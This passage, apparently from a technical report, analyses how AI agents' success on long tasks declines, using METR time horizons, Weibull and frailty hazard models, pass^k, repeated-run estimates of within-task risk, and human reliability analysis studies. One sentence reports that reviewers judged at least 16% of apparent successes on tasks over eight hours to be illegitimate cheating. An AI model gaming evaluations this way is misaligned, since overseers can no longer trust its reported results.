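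Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted the correction in February. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord was convinced because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been decisive, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as one without it.

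The ratios between METR's horizons already pointed in this direction. For a Weibull curve,

T80 / T50 = 0.32^(1/k)

so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio of a quarter corresponds to a k of about 0.83, and GPT-5's ratio of 0.18 to a k of about 0.67.

The table compares four curves that all have a 50% horizon of one hour. In the logistic curve, the odds of success halve each time task length doubles, as they roughly did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

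| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Weibull, k = 0.37 | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 66% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% | 20% |
| 16 hours | 0.002% | 3% | 14% | 6% |

For a given 50% horizon, a lower k therefore raises the success rate on tasks longer than the horizon and lowers it on shorter ones. If an agent and a group of people had the same 50% horizon, the people would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

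Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted no better than METR's logistic, and Ord described the logistic as fitting slightly better. Ord still leaned towards the Weibull, which he considered more plausible before looking at the data, but said there was not enough data to decide between them. The two curves differ most for very short and very long tasks, so they give very different horizons at 99% success.

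They agree, however, on a falling hazard. If the logistic curve in the table is read as a survival curve, its hazard rate is 1/(T50 + t), which is 1.7% per minute at the start of a task and half that after an hour. Read this way, METR's own curve implied a declining hazard for Claude 3.7 Sonnet before anyone fitted a Weibull.

Progress between models showed up mainly in λ, while k showed no clear trend. Doubling every horizon requires halving the hazard rate if the hazard is constant, but with k = 0.6 it requires cutting the hazard by only about a third at every point.

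Claude Opus 4.5 puzzled Ord. It had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, which is what a low, human-like k would produce. But Hamilton's estimate of its k was similar to other models', and its λ was close to the human value. Ord thought noise might explain this, since there is little data for any individual model.

### Why the curve does not show when an agent fails

Taken at face value, a k below 1 means that an agent's risk of failure is highest early in a task and falls as the task goes on, perhaps because an agent that is still on track after an hour has understood the job. This would be surprising, because in the experiments on long runs, models tended to become less accurate with length even when all their earlier answers were correct.

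But METR's data do not show when a run went wrong. A medical survival study follows the same patients and records when each one dies. In METR's data, as Nguyen and Fithian describe them, each record gives the agent, the task, the run, whether the run succeeded and how long the task takes a human. A failed run of a two-hour task could have gone wrong in its third minute or its last. The one-hour and two-hour points on the curve also come from different tasks, and a two-hour task is not a one-hour task continued for another hour.

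METR defines tasks in a way that largely rules out a possibility Ord had asked about, that a 16-hour task is just two eight-hour tasks in a row. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because different people could solve them in parallel. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. METR therefore describes the horizon as a measure of a task's difficulty. GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed another third, so a 50% success rate at a given length need not mean a 50% chance on each task.

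A success curve can suggest a constant hazard rate even when every failure happens early. Suppose an agent fails only by misreading its instructions, and any misreading happens in the first five minutes. Longer tasks have longer instructions, so it misreads 20% of one-hour tasks, 36% of two-hour tasks and 49% of three-hour tasks. Its success rates are therefore 80%, 64% and 51%, the same as a constant hazard per hour would give, even though it never fails after the fifth minute. Checking the agent's understanding at the start could prevent every failure, but a reviewer who examined its work every half hour would probably look too late.

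Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relation between the logarithm of human time and difficulty with a flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better. Difficulty for AI systems hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily elsewhere. This flat stretch is hard to explain as survival within a task, because agents would have to almost never fail between the second and the 30th minute. It is more likely that the suite's two-minute tasks happen to be nearly as hard for AI as its 30-minute tasks.

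Other properties of the data can lower k without any change in risk during a run. Ord recognised in 2025 that mixing easy and hard tasks of the same length can do this. Random errors in the human times can too. If some tasks labelled as one hour really take 20 minutes and others take three hours, success changes more gradually with the labelled length than with the true length. Cheating may also inflate success rates on long tasks. Metavert reports that on tasks of more than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate.

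To measure the hazard within a task, researchers would have to check runs partway through. Suppose an agent completes a particular two-hour task half the time, and an engineer can tell at the one-hour point which runs have already failed. If the hazard is constant, 29% of runs should fail in the first hour and 29% of the survivors in the second. With k = 0.6, 37% should fail in the first hour and 21% of the survivors in the second.

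## How differences in difficulty produce non-exponential success curves

Differences in difficulty between steps or between tasks can make a success curve non-exponential, even if an agent's risk never changes during a run.

Suppose an agent works on 20-step tasks. Most steps are easy, and the agent gets each of them right 99.9% of the time. One step in 20 is hard, and the agent gets it right half the time. The average step accuracy is 97.4%, which predicts a success rate of 59% over 20 steps. The true rate depends on where the hard steps fall:

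| Where the hard steps fall | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| One in every task | 49% |
| At random | 59% |
| All in the same tasks (one task in 20 has only hard steps) | 93% |

### Uneven steps and uneven tasks

If every task has 19 steps with 99.9% accuracy and one hard step with 50% accuracy, the success rate is 0.999^19 × 0.5, or 49%. Twenty steps with 96.5% accuracy each would give the same success rate, and 96.5% is the geometric mean of the step accuracies. The geometric mean is lower than the ordinary average unless all the steps are equally accurate, so a forecast based on the average is too high.

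The overestimate is tiny when every step is fairly reliable. If half of the migration's 60 steps have a 2% error rate and the others have none, the success rate is 54.5%, compared with 54.7% if every step has a 1% error rate. The overestimate becomes serious when a task contains a step that the agent often gets wrong, such as a hard move in Checkers Jumping.

Differences between tasks have the opposite effect, which can be much larger. Suppose the agent's step accuracy is 99.9% on half its tasks and 95% on the other half, for an average of 97.45%, and any error makes the task fail.

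| Steps completed | True success rate | Prediction from the average | Hard tasks among those not yet failed | Chance of failing at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 2.55% |
| 10 | 79% | 77% | 38% | 1.95% |
| 50 | 51% | 27% | 7% | 0.47% |
| 100 | 46% | 8% | 0.7% | 0.13% |
| 200 | 41% | 0.6% | 0.004% | 0.10% |

At 200 steps, the agent completes 82% of the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones, for an average of 41%. The prediction from the average is far too low because it is calculated for a task of medium difficulty, and the tasks are all either easy or hard. If p is the chance of success at each step and n is the number of steps, p^n curves upward as p rises, so the average of p^n over the tasks can't be lower than the average p raised to the power n.

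### Why the hazard falls when no task gets safer

The last column of the table falls from 2.55% to 0.10%, although the risk per step stays at 5% in every hard task and 0.1% in every easy one. The hard tasks fail early, so easy tasks make up a growing share of those that remain.

Vaupel and Yashin (1983), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, give the example of released prisoners, who as a group become less likely to reoffend as time passes, even though individual prisoners may not be changing. If 60% of them have a constant hazard of 0.06 and the rest have one of 0.01, the group's hazard starts at 0.04 and falls towards 0.01. Vaupel and Yashin warn that mistaking the group's pattern for the individual's can lead to bad policy. An engineer who saw the falling hazard in the table might supervise the agent only for the first 50 steps. But a hard task that reaches step 100 is still as likely to fail at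 the next step as it was at the start, so it would be better to supervise hard tasks throughout.

The proof is short. If a share wᵢ of the tasks has the constant hazard λᵢ, the share that has not failed by time t is

S(t) = w₁e^(−λ₁t) + w₂e^(−λ₂t) + …

and the group's hazard is the average λ among those remaining tasks. Differentiating that average gives (average λ)² − (average of λ²), which is minus the variance of λ. Vaupel and Missov (2014), in *Unobserved population heterogeneity*, state the general rule, which also covers hazards that change:

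change in the group's hazard = average change in the individual hazards − variance of the individual hazards

With constant individual hazards, the first term is zero, so the group's hazard falls for as long as the remaining tasks differ.

The group's hazard can fall even if individual hazards rise, as long as hazards vary enough within the group. In *How Pooling Failure Data May Reverse Increasing Failure Rates*, Gurland and Sethuraman (1994) consider a mixture in which 70% of the items wear out and 30% have a low, constant hazard. The pooled hazard starts to fall when about half of the items that wear out are still working.

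### Proschan's air conditioners

The classic data come from air-conditioning systems on a fleet of Boeing 720 jets. Proschan (2000), in *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate*, a reprint of a 1963 paper, found that the systems seemed less likely to fail the longer they had run since their last failure. Equipment that wears out would normally become more likely to fail with use.

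*On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007) describes how Proschan tested each aircraft's failures for a trend, combined the results and found no significant trend. After a further test, Proschan accepted that the intervals between failures were exponential on each aircraft, with a rate that could differ between aircraft. The pooled intervals, however, showed a falling failure rate. Proschan explained this with a theorem that a mixture of distributions whose failure rates never rise also has a failure rate that never rises.

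*On Weighted Generalized Entropy for Double Truncated Distribution* (2020) lists 30 intervals for one aircraft, number 7912. They range from one to 261 flying hours and average about 60. An exponential distribution with that average would put half of the intervals below 41 hours, and 16 of the 30 are that short.

But the individual aircraft may not have had constant failure rates. *Finite-horizon maintenance under geometric-process models* (2026) plots the failures in order and finds that they became more frequent over time on aircraft 7912 and less frequent on aircraft 7913. If those trends are real, even one aircraft's intervals mix shorter and longer ones, and pooling them can produce a falling hazard in the same way.

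Proschan's result also gives a quick way to check for a mixture by plotting survival on a logarithmic scale, where a single exponential is a straight line and a mixture of different exponentials bends upward from it. The University of Surrey's *Christmas, the perfect time to read up on the failure statistics* (2013) suggests using this check to study crystals forming in small droplets that look identical, though some may contain an invisible speck of dirt that speeds up crystallisation. Two database migrations can likewise look equally hard until the agent finds misleading column names in one of the databases.

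### The frailty model

Real tasks have more than two levels of difficulty. Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979), in *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, developed methods for human populations in which every person has a different, unobserved frailty z that multiplies a shared hazard. If tasks also differ in frailty and share a constant hazard λ, an agent is twice as likely to fail at each moment on a task with z = 2 as on one with z = 1, and it completes a task of length t and frailty z with probability e^(−zλt).

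The success curve for the whole collection is the average of this expression over z. Vaupel and colleagues assumed that z has a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions for positive quantities. If its mean is 1 and its variance is v, the average of e^(−zx) is (1 + vx)^(−1/v). Setting x = λt gives

S(t) = (1 + vλt)^(−1/v)

The group's hazard is λ/(1 + vλt), which falls as t grows. When v is close to zero, all the tasks are about equally hard and the curve is almost exponential. The table uses an average hazard of 1% per step.

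| Steps | Exponential (v = 0) | v = 0.5 | v = 1 | v = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| 60 | 55% | 59% | 63% | 67% |
| 200 | 14% | 25% | 33% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 3% | 9% | 22% |

Ten-step tasks reveal almost nothing about v, but it makes a huge difference to the forecast for 1,000 steps.

With v = 1, a tenth of the tasks have more than 2.3 times the average hazard, and another tenth have about a tenth of the average or less. The formula becomes 1/(1 + λt), the logistic curve on which the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. METR's curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was close to this. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that tasks with constant hazards can produce any logistic horizon curve whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. GPT-5's ratio of 0.18 meets this condition. Differences in difficulty could also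 explain the Weibull fits with k below 1, so those fits do not show that an agent becomes safer as it works.

Extrapolating with the gamma formula is risky because success on very long tasks depends almost entirely on the tasks with the lowest error rates. In the earlier example with two kinds of task, no task has an error rate below 0.1%, so success falls exponentially again once the hard tasks have failed. A gamma distribution includes some tasks with almost no risk, so the hazard keeps falling. An engineer who has seen only short tasks cannot tell which assumption is more accurate.

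Vaupel and colleagues also concluded that standard methods underestimate how fast individual people age, because the frailest die first and leave a healthier population behind. Differences in task difficulty could similarly hide a decline in an agent's accuracy during long runs.

### The order of the steps

The hazard can also fall within each task because the hardest step comes first. Suppose every task begins with gaining access to a database, which the agent manages 80% of the time, and the agent succeeds at each later step 99.9% of the time. It would then complete 79% of ten-step tasks and 66% of 200-step tasks. An exponential curve through the ten-step result would predict 1% at 200 steps.

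In this case, an agent that gets past the first step has a lower risk of failure from then on, whatever the task. The engineer can fix the access problem or check for it at the start, whereas with a mixture of easy and hard tasks, the engineer would need to identify the hard ones.

The success curve would be the same if the hard step came last. Suppose the agent has to move the new database into service at the end of every task and manages this 80% of the time. Most failures would then happen at the last step, but the agent would still face one 20% risk per task, however long the task is.

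### When longer tasks have harder steps

If steps are harder in longer tasks, the success rate falls faster than exponentially as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent's error rate per step is 0.1% in ten-step tasks, 1% in 100-step tasks and 2% in 200-step tasks. It would complete 99%, 37% and 2% of them, respectively. With a constant error rate of 0.1%, it would complete 99%, 90% and 82%.

Longer migrations could easily have a higher error rate per step, because a larger database usually has more queries that depend on each column. If the error rate per step grows in proportion to length, doubling the length roughly quadruples the accumulated risk, and the success curve is close to a Weibull with k = 2.

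Zhao proves that the right mixture of difficulties can turn a Weibull curve for individual tasks into one with any lower k, including an exact exponential (k = 1). If the mixture is the same at every task length, the k fitted to a whole collection of tasks is therefore only a lower limit on the k of the individual tasks. Even a perfect exponential fit would not have shown that agents have the constant hazard Ord first proposed. A k above 1 for individual tasks could mean either that risk rises during a run or that difficulty grows faster than the time a human needs.

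### How much difficulty varies in METR's tasks

Tasks of similar length in METR's data vary widely in difficulty. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, analysed the data with an item-response model, a tool from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the test-takers are AI models and the questions are METR's tasks. Moss assumed that a task's difficulty depends on the logarithm of the time it takes humans, plus a random amount specific to that task. By this estimate, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI as an average task 4.7 times as long.

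Moss therefore distinguishes two meanings of an 80% time horizon: the length at which an agent has an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty, and the length at which it completes 80% of all tasks. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance on an average 15-minute task, and its odds of success halve with each doubling of length. Its chance drops to 46% on a 15-minute task that is 4.7 times harder in Moss's sense, but rises only to 95% on one that is 4.7 times easier. The hard tasks therefore lower the average more than the easy ones raise it. At one hour, where the agent has a 50% chance on an average task, the two effects cancel, so both definitions give the same 50% horizon.

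For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculated an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty but 0.8 minutes over all tasks. METR's figure was 15 minutes, and Moss argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long.

That conclusion is doubtful. In the comments on Moss's post, a METR researcher pointed out that METR fits its curve to every run of every task, so the curve already reflects much of the spread. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar statistical model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. The statistician suspected that Moss's estimate of the spread included errors in the human times, which make some tasks look unusually hard or easy for their length. Moss agreed that modelling the human times properly would probably narrow the gap.

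Nguyen and Fithian also allowed difficulty to vary among tasks that take humans the same time. They judge human time to be a good predictor of difficulty across METR's suite as a whole, but a poor one between two and 30 minutes, where difficulty rises little with human time. Improving a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than improving it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Moss had found little curvature in the relationship between human time and difficulty.

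An agent's success rate barely changes across the flat stretch and then falls more steeply. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for difficulty to keep rising steadily beyond the current maximum task length of about 30 hours, so longer tasks could produce another flat stretch or a steep one.

Human time is an even weaker guide across different kinds of work. According to METR (2026), time horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter. An hour spent writing database queries could therefore pose a very different risk from an hour spent clicking through an administrator's screens. To forecast the migration from METR's software results, an engineer would first need to know how much of the job requires the agent to use a graphical interface.

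## What repeated runs of the same task reveal

Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its runs on one-hour tasks. It might solve half of the tasks every time and the rest never, or it might have a 50% chance on every task. Running each task once gives a success rate of 50% in both cases. If the agent runs each task twice, it succeeds both times on half of the tasks in the first case and on a quarter of them in the second.

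Repeated runs show how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* uses this information to test whether the hazard rate falls, stays constant or rises within a task, which a success curve alone cannot show.

### Three hazards behind one curve

Zhao writes METR's logistic curve as

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. Each time the task length doubles, the odds of success fall by a factor of 2^β. (This β is the one in METR's own formula divided by ln 2.)

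Zhao proves that if every task has a Weibull hazard with the same shape k and tasks differ only in their frailty, k can have any value from β upwards. A constant hazard (k = 1) is therefore possible whenever β is at most 1. For example, a curve with β = 0.8 is consistent with a hazard that falls within each task (k = 0.8), stays constant (k = 1) or rises (k = 2).

All three can produce the same curve if each is paired with a different spread in task difficulty. With k = 2, the risk on any one task grows quickly with length, so tasks have to differ enormously in difficulty for the overall success rate to decline gradually. With k = 0.8, a smaller spread is enough.

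### Finding the shape from pairs of runs

Zhao's remedy has four steps:

1. Run each task at least twice.
2. Plot the single-run success rate against human time, on a scale where each unit is a doubling.
3. On the same scale, plot the chance that two runs of a task both succeed.
4. Measure how far the second curve lies to the left of the first. If runs of the same task are independent, the distance is 1/k.

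With a constant hazard, doing a one-hour task twice carries the same total risk as doing a two-hour task of the same frailty once. The chance of succeeding twice at the one-hour task therefore equals the chance of succeeding once at a task one doubling longer. With k = 2, doubling a task's length quadruples the risk, so the risk doubles when the task is only 1.41 times as long, which is half a doubling in length, or 1/k.

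To work out one point, take β = 0.8, a 50% horizon of one hour and k = 2. Two runs of a one-hour task are equivalent to one run of a task that takes 60 × 1.41, or 85 minutes. The single-run curve gives

1 / (1 + 1.41^0.8) = 1 / 2.32 = 43%

The table compares the three shapes for one-hour tasks.

| Hazard within a task | k | Shift in doublings | Equivalent single run | One run succeeds | Two runs both succeed |
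|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.8 | 1.25 | 143 minutes | 50% | 33% |
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 120 minutes | 50% | 36% |
| Rising | 2 | 0.5 | 85 minutes | 50% | 43% |

Only three percentage points separate the falling hazard from the constant one, so telling them apart takes a lot of tasks.

Inferring the direction of the hazard does not require the Weibull formula. If the hazard never rises during a task, doubling the task's length at most doubles the total risk. A single task must then be at least twice as long to match the risk of two runs, so the shift is at least one doubling everywhere. A shorter shift is evidence that the hazard rises during at least part of the task.

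### pass^k and the power of the average

The second curve in Zhao's method shows how pass^2, a common reliability score, changes with task length. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the probability that k separate runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks, for customer-service agents that need to behave consistently. Here k is the number of runs, not the Weibull shape.

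If an agent succeeds in c of its n runs on a task, the estimate for that task is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With six successes in eight runs, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 54%. Squaring 6/8 gives 56%, which is slightly too high on average.

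In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single runs on the benchmark's retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight runs of a task, was only about 25%. Yao and colleagues took the drop as a sign of inconsistency, but the agent's failures were concentrated in certain tasks. If it had had a 61% chance on every task, it would have succeeded in all eight runs on only 2% of them.

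*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) proves that if runs are independent given the task, pass^k is never lower than the k-th power of the average success rate. The two are equal only if every task has the same chance of success. For two runs, the gap is the variance of that chance across tasks, as in Eckhardt and Lee's formula for two programs failing together. The paper suggests using the gap as a quick check for hidden differences between tasks. However, a gap calculated over a whole benchmark also includes differences due to task length, which Zhao's method avoids by comparing tasks of the same length.

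The gap is still large for recent agents. *E-Bench* (2026) tests agents on changes to the data in software products, with three runs per task. The table compares the best agent, Kimi-K3, with a hypothetical agent that has the same average success rate but is equally likely to succeed on every task.

| Result over three runs | Kimi-K3 | Equal chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 73.8% | 73.8% |
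| All three succeed | 58.8% | 40.2% |
| None succeeds | 12.4% | 1.8% |

The figure a company needs depends on whether it repeats one task or assigns different ones. Kimi-K3 succeeds on all three runs 59% of the time when it repeats one randomly chosen task, but 40% of the time when it does three different tasks, chosen independently.

Many benchmarks cannot supply these figures. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which used ten runs on each of 500 tasks, notes that related work often reports a success rate from a single run.

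### What METR's repeated runs show

METR's public data include sets of repeated runs by one AI on one task. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of these sets were unanimous, meaning all successes or all failures. A model in which runs are independent and success depends only on the AI and the task's length predicts about 60%. Even that prediction is high because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given AI.

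The extra agreement shows that whether an AI succeeds depends heavily on factors other than task length. The agreement alone does not show a rising hazard, because even with k = 0.8, as in the earlier example, runs agree more often than independent runs with equal chances of success would.

Merlet Echavarría's *The reliability gap* (2026), which Zhao cites, used METR's data to find the task length at which all four runs of a task succeed half the time. On average, this length was 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon in METR's first data release and 2.39 times shorter in the second. At either ratio, an agent with a 12-hour horizon would have a four-run horizon of about five hours.

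Merlet Echavarría presents this as a shortfall in reliability. But under Zhao's model, a constant hazard would make the four-run horizon a quarter of the ordinary one, or three hours in this example. In general, the ordinary horizon is 4^(1/k) times the four-run horizon, so the observed ratios correspond to a k of about 1.6, which means the hazard is rising.

Zhao estimated k separately for each AI model, fitting a logistic curve to the single-run results and then finding the shift that best matched the pairs. The first release has 170 tasks and 41,629 runs, and the second has 228 tasks and 24,008 runs. The two releases share 155 tasks, so the second is not an independent replication.

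A 95% interval for 1/k entirely above 1 would have indicated a falling hazard, but none of the more than 600 combinations of AI model and analysis method produced one. Zhao treats this as a failure to detect falling hazards, not as evidence that there are none.

The results go further for leading models, which Zhao defines as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. The table uses only pairs of runs from different batches, because a shared technical problem might make runs launched together agree. A value below 1 indicates a rising hazard.

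| Release | Model | Estimate of 1/k | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | o4-mini | 0.38 | 0.20 to 0.76 |
| First | o3 | 0.39 | 0.17 to 0.76 |
| First | GPT-5 | 0.30 | 0.12 to 0.54 |
| First | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.43 | 0.16 to 0.79 |
| First | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.24 | 0.03 to 0.61 |
| Second | Claude Opus 4 | 0.67 | 0.37 to 1.19 |
| Second | o3 | 0.46 | 0.21 to 0.88 |
| Second | GPT-5 | 0.45 | 0.23 to 0.82 |
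| Second | GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.52 | 0.27 to 0.97 |
| Second | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.57 | 0.28 to 1.05 |

All five intervals from the first release lie below 1, and the estimates correspond to a k between about 2.3 and 4.1. In the second release, three of the five intervals lie below 1. The other five leading models in that release had too few tasks with runs in different batches to estimate an interval. When Zhao used all pairs, the intervals for nine of the ten leading models lay below 1.

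The second result depends on how METR obtained the human times. When Zhao kept only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, none of the ten intervals lay entirely below 1. When Zhao kept only tasks with estimated times, none of the six available intervals did. The median of 1/k across all models, leading or not, was 0.66 for all tasks, 0.78 for timed tasks and 0.98 for tasks with estimated times. Fewer models had enough data for the last figure.

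For o3 and GPT-5 in the first release, even the single-run curve weakly suggests a rising hazard. Zhao's fits have slopes of 1.07 and 1.11, and k cannot be lower than the slope. But this evidence depends on the fitting method, since the horizons that METR published for GPT-5 in 2025 imply a slope of only about 0.8. METR (2026) later found that its original method had made all the curves slightly too shallow.

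### What could overturn the result

The most obvious problem is that runs of the same task may not be independent. If a server fault makes several runs fail together, their results agree more than the task's difficulty can explain, and the hazard seems to rise even though it doesn't. Comparing runs from different batches avoids this problem unless the cause persists from one batch to the next.

Zhao also checked whether pairs from the same batch agreed more often than pairs from different batches. In the second release, the extra correlation for leading models was between −0.35 and 0.07, below the minimum of 0.26 needed to turn any of their estimates into a constant hazard. In the first release, the range was −0.43 to 0.82, too wide to rule out the 0.57 to 0.77 needed there. The finding of rising hazards in the first release therefore depends on the comparison between batches.

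Selective reruns are harder to check. If researchers rerun long tasks more often when they are hard, the tasks with at least two runs are no longer typical of their length. Zhao tested two invented rerun rules with a constant true hazard, so 1/k should have been 1. The method gave 1.14 and 1.73, wrongly indicating a falling hazard. Other rules might bias the estimate in the opposite direction. In a similar example, cleaning the data by dropping tasks that every model or no model solves gave 1.69.

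Errors in the human times probably make a rising hazard harder to detect. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. If these errors are random, recorded times are more spread out than true times, which increases the distance between Zhao's two curves. In Zhao's examples, this made 1/k 6% to 11% too high.

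If an expert instead labels a varied group of tasks "four hours" and their true lengths scatter around that label, the errors don't change the shift. Zhao tried a correction that adds more noise to the times, measures the effect and extrapolates back to zero noise. It lowered the median 1/k for leading models from 0.39 to 0.34 in the first release and from 0.52 to 0.43 in the second. But the correction is too large if the true lengths scatter around the labels.

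The mix of tasks could matter more. Most of METR's longer tasks have estimated human times, so comparing short tasks with long ones partly means comparing timed tasks with estimated ones. In two of Zhao's examples where the mix changed with length, a true value of 0.5 was estimated as 0.70 and 0.32. A few tasks can also strongly affect the result. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from about 12 hours to about seven, mainly because the model did very well on a handful of public research-engineering tasks.

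The assumed shape of the curves is another weakness. If Zhao's Weibull model is right, groups of three runs should give the same k as pairs. The two estimates differed significantly for three of 31 models in the first release and five of 20 in the second. The test for a rising hazard does not need the Weibull formula, but it assumes that the logistic curve fits the single-run results. When Zhao replaced that curve with a more flexible one, the intervals became too wide to support any conclusion.

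### Is a long task a short task continued?

Even if all these estimates are right, k shows how risk changes during a run only if a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that continues for another hour.

If the premise holds, a k of 2 means the agent becomes more likely to fail as it works, for example because earlier errors lead to new ones. An engineer might then divide the job or check the later steps more closely. If the premise is false, a k of 2 means only that a task twice as long has four times the total risk, and the extra risk might be present from the first step. METR's data fit both explanations because each task appears at only one length.

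Mahendrakar's *Three hazards under one horizon* (2026) argues that rival accounts of agent failure describe different levels of the same data. An agent's accuracy could decline from step to step within a run while its success rate over a varied set of tasks follows a logistic curve with a falling hazard. Mahendrakar concludes that the choice of account barely affects the trend in 50% horizons but affects every forecast of high reliability. The paper recommends that researchers run each task repeatedly and report how success rates vary between tasks, as well as the average.

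To test the premise, researchers would have to observe one task at several lengths. An engineer could create versions of the database migration that end after 15, 30 and 60 steps, with a check of the result at each end point, and run each version many times on the same database. Suppose the agent completes the 15-step version 90% of the time. The success rates on the longer versions would then depend on k as follows:

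| k | 15 steps | 30 steps | 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 90% | 83% | 73% |
| 1 | 90% | 81% | 66% |
| 2 | 90% | 66% | 19% |

With 100 runs of each version, the margin of error is usually less than ten percentage points. That is enough to recognise a k of 2, but not to distinguish 0.8 from 1. The engineer would have to repeat the experiment on other databases and estimate k separately for each, because pooling the results would again mix tasks of different difficulty.

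The versions should also have the same instructions at the start. An agent that has read a plan for 60 steps may do worse on the first 15 than one that has read only those 15. The engineer could measure this effect by giving some agents the full plan but stopping them at step 15. A rising hazard could still come from harder late steps, a longer record or earlier errors. Starting some runs from a later step, with a correct history or a planted error, would help separate these causes and show how often the agent recovers from errors.

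## How accurate human reliability analysis is, and whether AI can supply its inputs

THERP's estimates depend on human error probabilities that Swain and Guttmann mostly extrapolated or estimated by judgement. Researchers have since compared the estimates of several HRA methods with observed failure rates. Analysts are better at recognising which actions are hard than at estimating how often people will fail at them, and forecasting success on a long procedure requires those failure rates.

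### Estimates compared with known error rates

In the 1990s Barry Kirwan and colleagues asked 30 practising analysts to estimate 30 error probabilities that the researchers already knew from real data. Ten analysts used THERP and ten used HEART, which takes an error rate for a general type of task and multiplies it for adverse conditions. The other ten used JHEDI, a quicker screening method. *The Validation of Three Human Reliability Quantification Techniques* (Kirwan and colleagues, 1997) reports that 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the real value. For 23 of the 30 analysts, the estimates correlated significantly with the real values. *Review of human reliability assessment methods* (Bell and Holroyd, 2009) notes that no technique outperformed the others.

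A factor of ten is a lenient standard. If real error rates were spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between one in 10,000 and one in ten, someone who answered 0.3% every time would be within a factor of ten for two-thirds of them. The correlations are therefore better evidence of skill than the 72%.

Errors of that size can ruin a forecast. For the 60-step migration with a 1% error rate per step, an analyst whose error-rate estimates were all ten times too low would predict a 94% chance of success instead of 55%, and one whose estimates were all ten times too high would predict 0.2%.

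### Crews in the Halden simulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later supported a larger test with organisations from ten countries. The NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) describes how 14 licensed crews handled simulated accidents at Halden in Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts used a variety of methods to make 14 sets of predictions for 15 required actions. The teams did not know how the crews had performed, and the staff who analysed the crews' performance did not know the predictions.

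Each accident had an ordinary and a complicated version. In one accident, a tube ruptures in a steam generator, and the crew has to work out which generator is leaking and isolate it. When some radiation indicators also failed, seven of the 14 crews failed to do this. In another, the plant loses the water supply to its steam generators, and the crew has to start emergency cooling before the generators dry out. When two of the three water-level readings were faulty, seven of the ten crews whose runs could be analysed failed. Crews had the level trends on display but were focused on the procedure for restoring the water supply, and did not work out what the levels really were.

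Even without the highest and lowest prediction for each action, the analysts' predictions differed by up to a factor of 100 for the tube ruptures and by about a factor of ten for the loss of water. Many predictions for the hardest actions were too low. No method's predictions were consistently too high or too low, so NRC warns against relying on any of the methods for a deliberately cautious first estimate.

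Rankings were somewhat better. The teams' combined predictions put the four hardest tube-rupture actions in the right order but barely separated the five easier ones. Individual teams often got the order wrong.

One cause of the low estimates was the assumption that diagnosis ends once a crew opens the right procedure, when crews kept interpreting readings and making decisions as they worked through it. An analyst could make the same mistake about the migration agent. Even with a sound plan, the agent has to judge at each step whether the database is in the state the plan was written for.

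The loss-of-water accident also tested THERP's rule for dependence. Seven crews failed to start the emergency cooling before the generators dried out, but all seven started it before the reactor core was damaged. Most teams had used a THERP-based dependence model and predicted too many second failures. Under high dependence, each crew would have had at least a 50% chance of failing again, so all seven would have succeeded less than 1% of the time. Moderate dependence fits the result, since it gives seven successes about a third of the time. The researchers advise analysts to consider what new information the crew receives after the first failure, rather than mainly whether the crew, procedure and location are the same.

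Fourteen crews are too few to measure a low error rate. When none of them failed at an action, the 90% interval for the failure probability ran from 0.01% to 13%. Almost any prediction for an easy action would have been consistent with that interval.

### Analysts who use the same method

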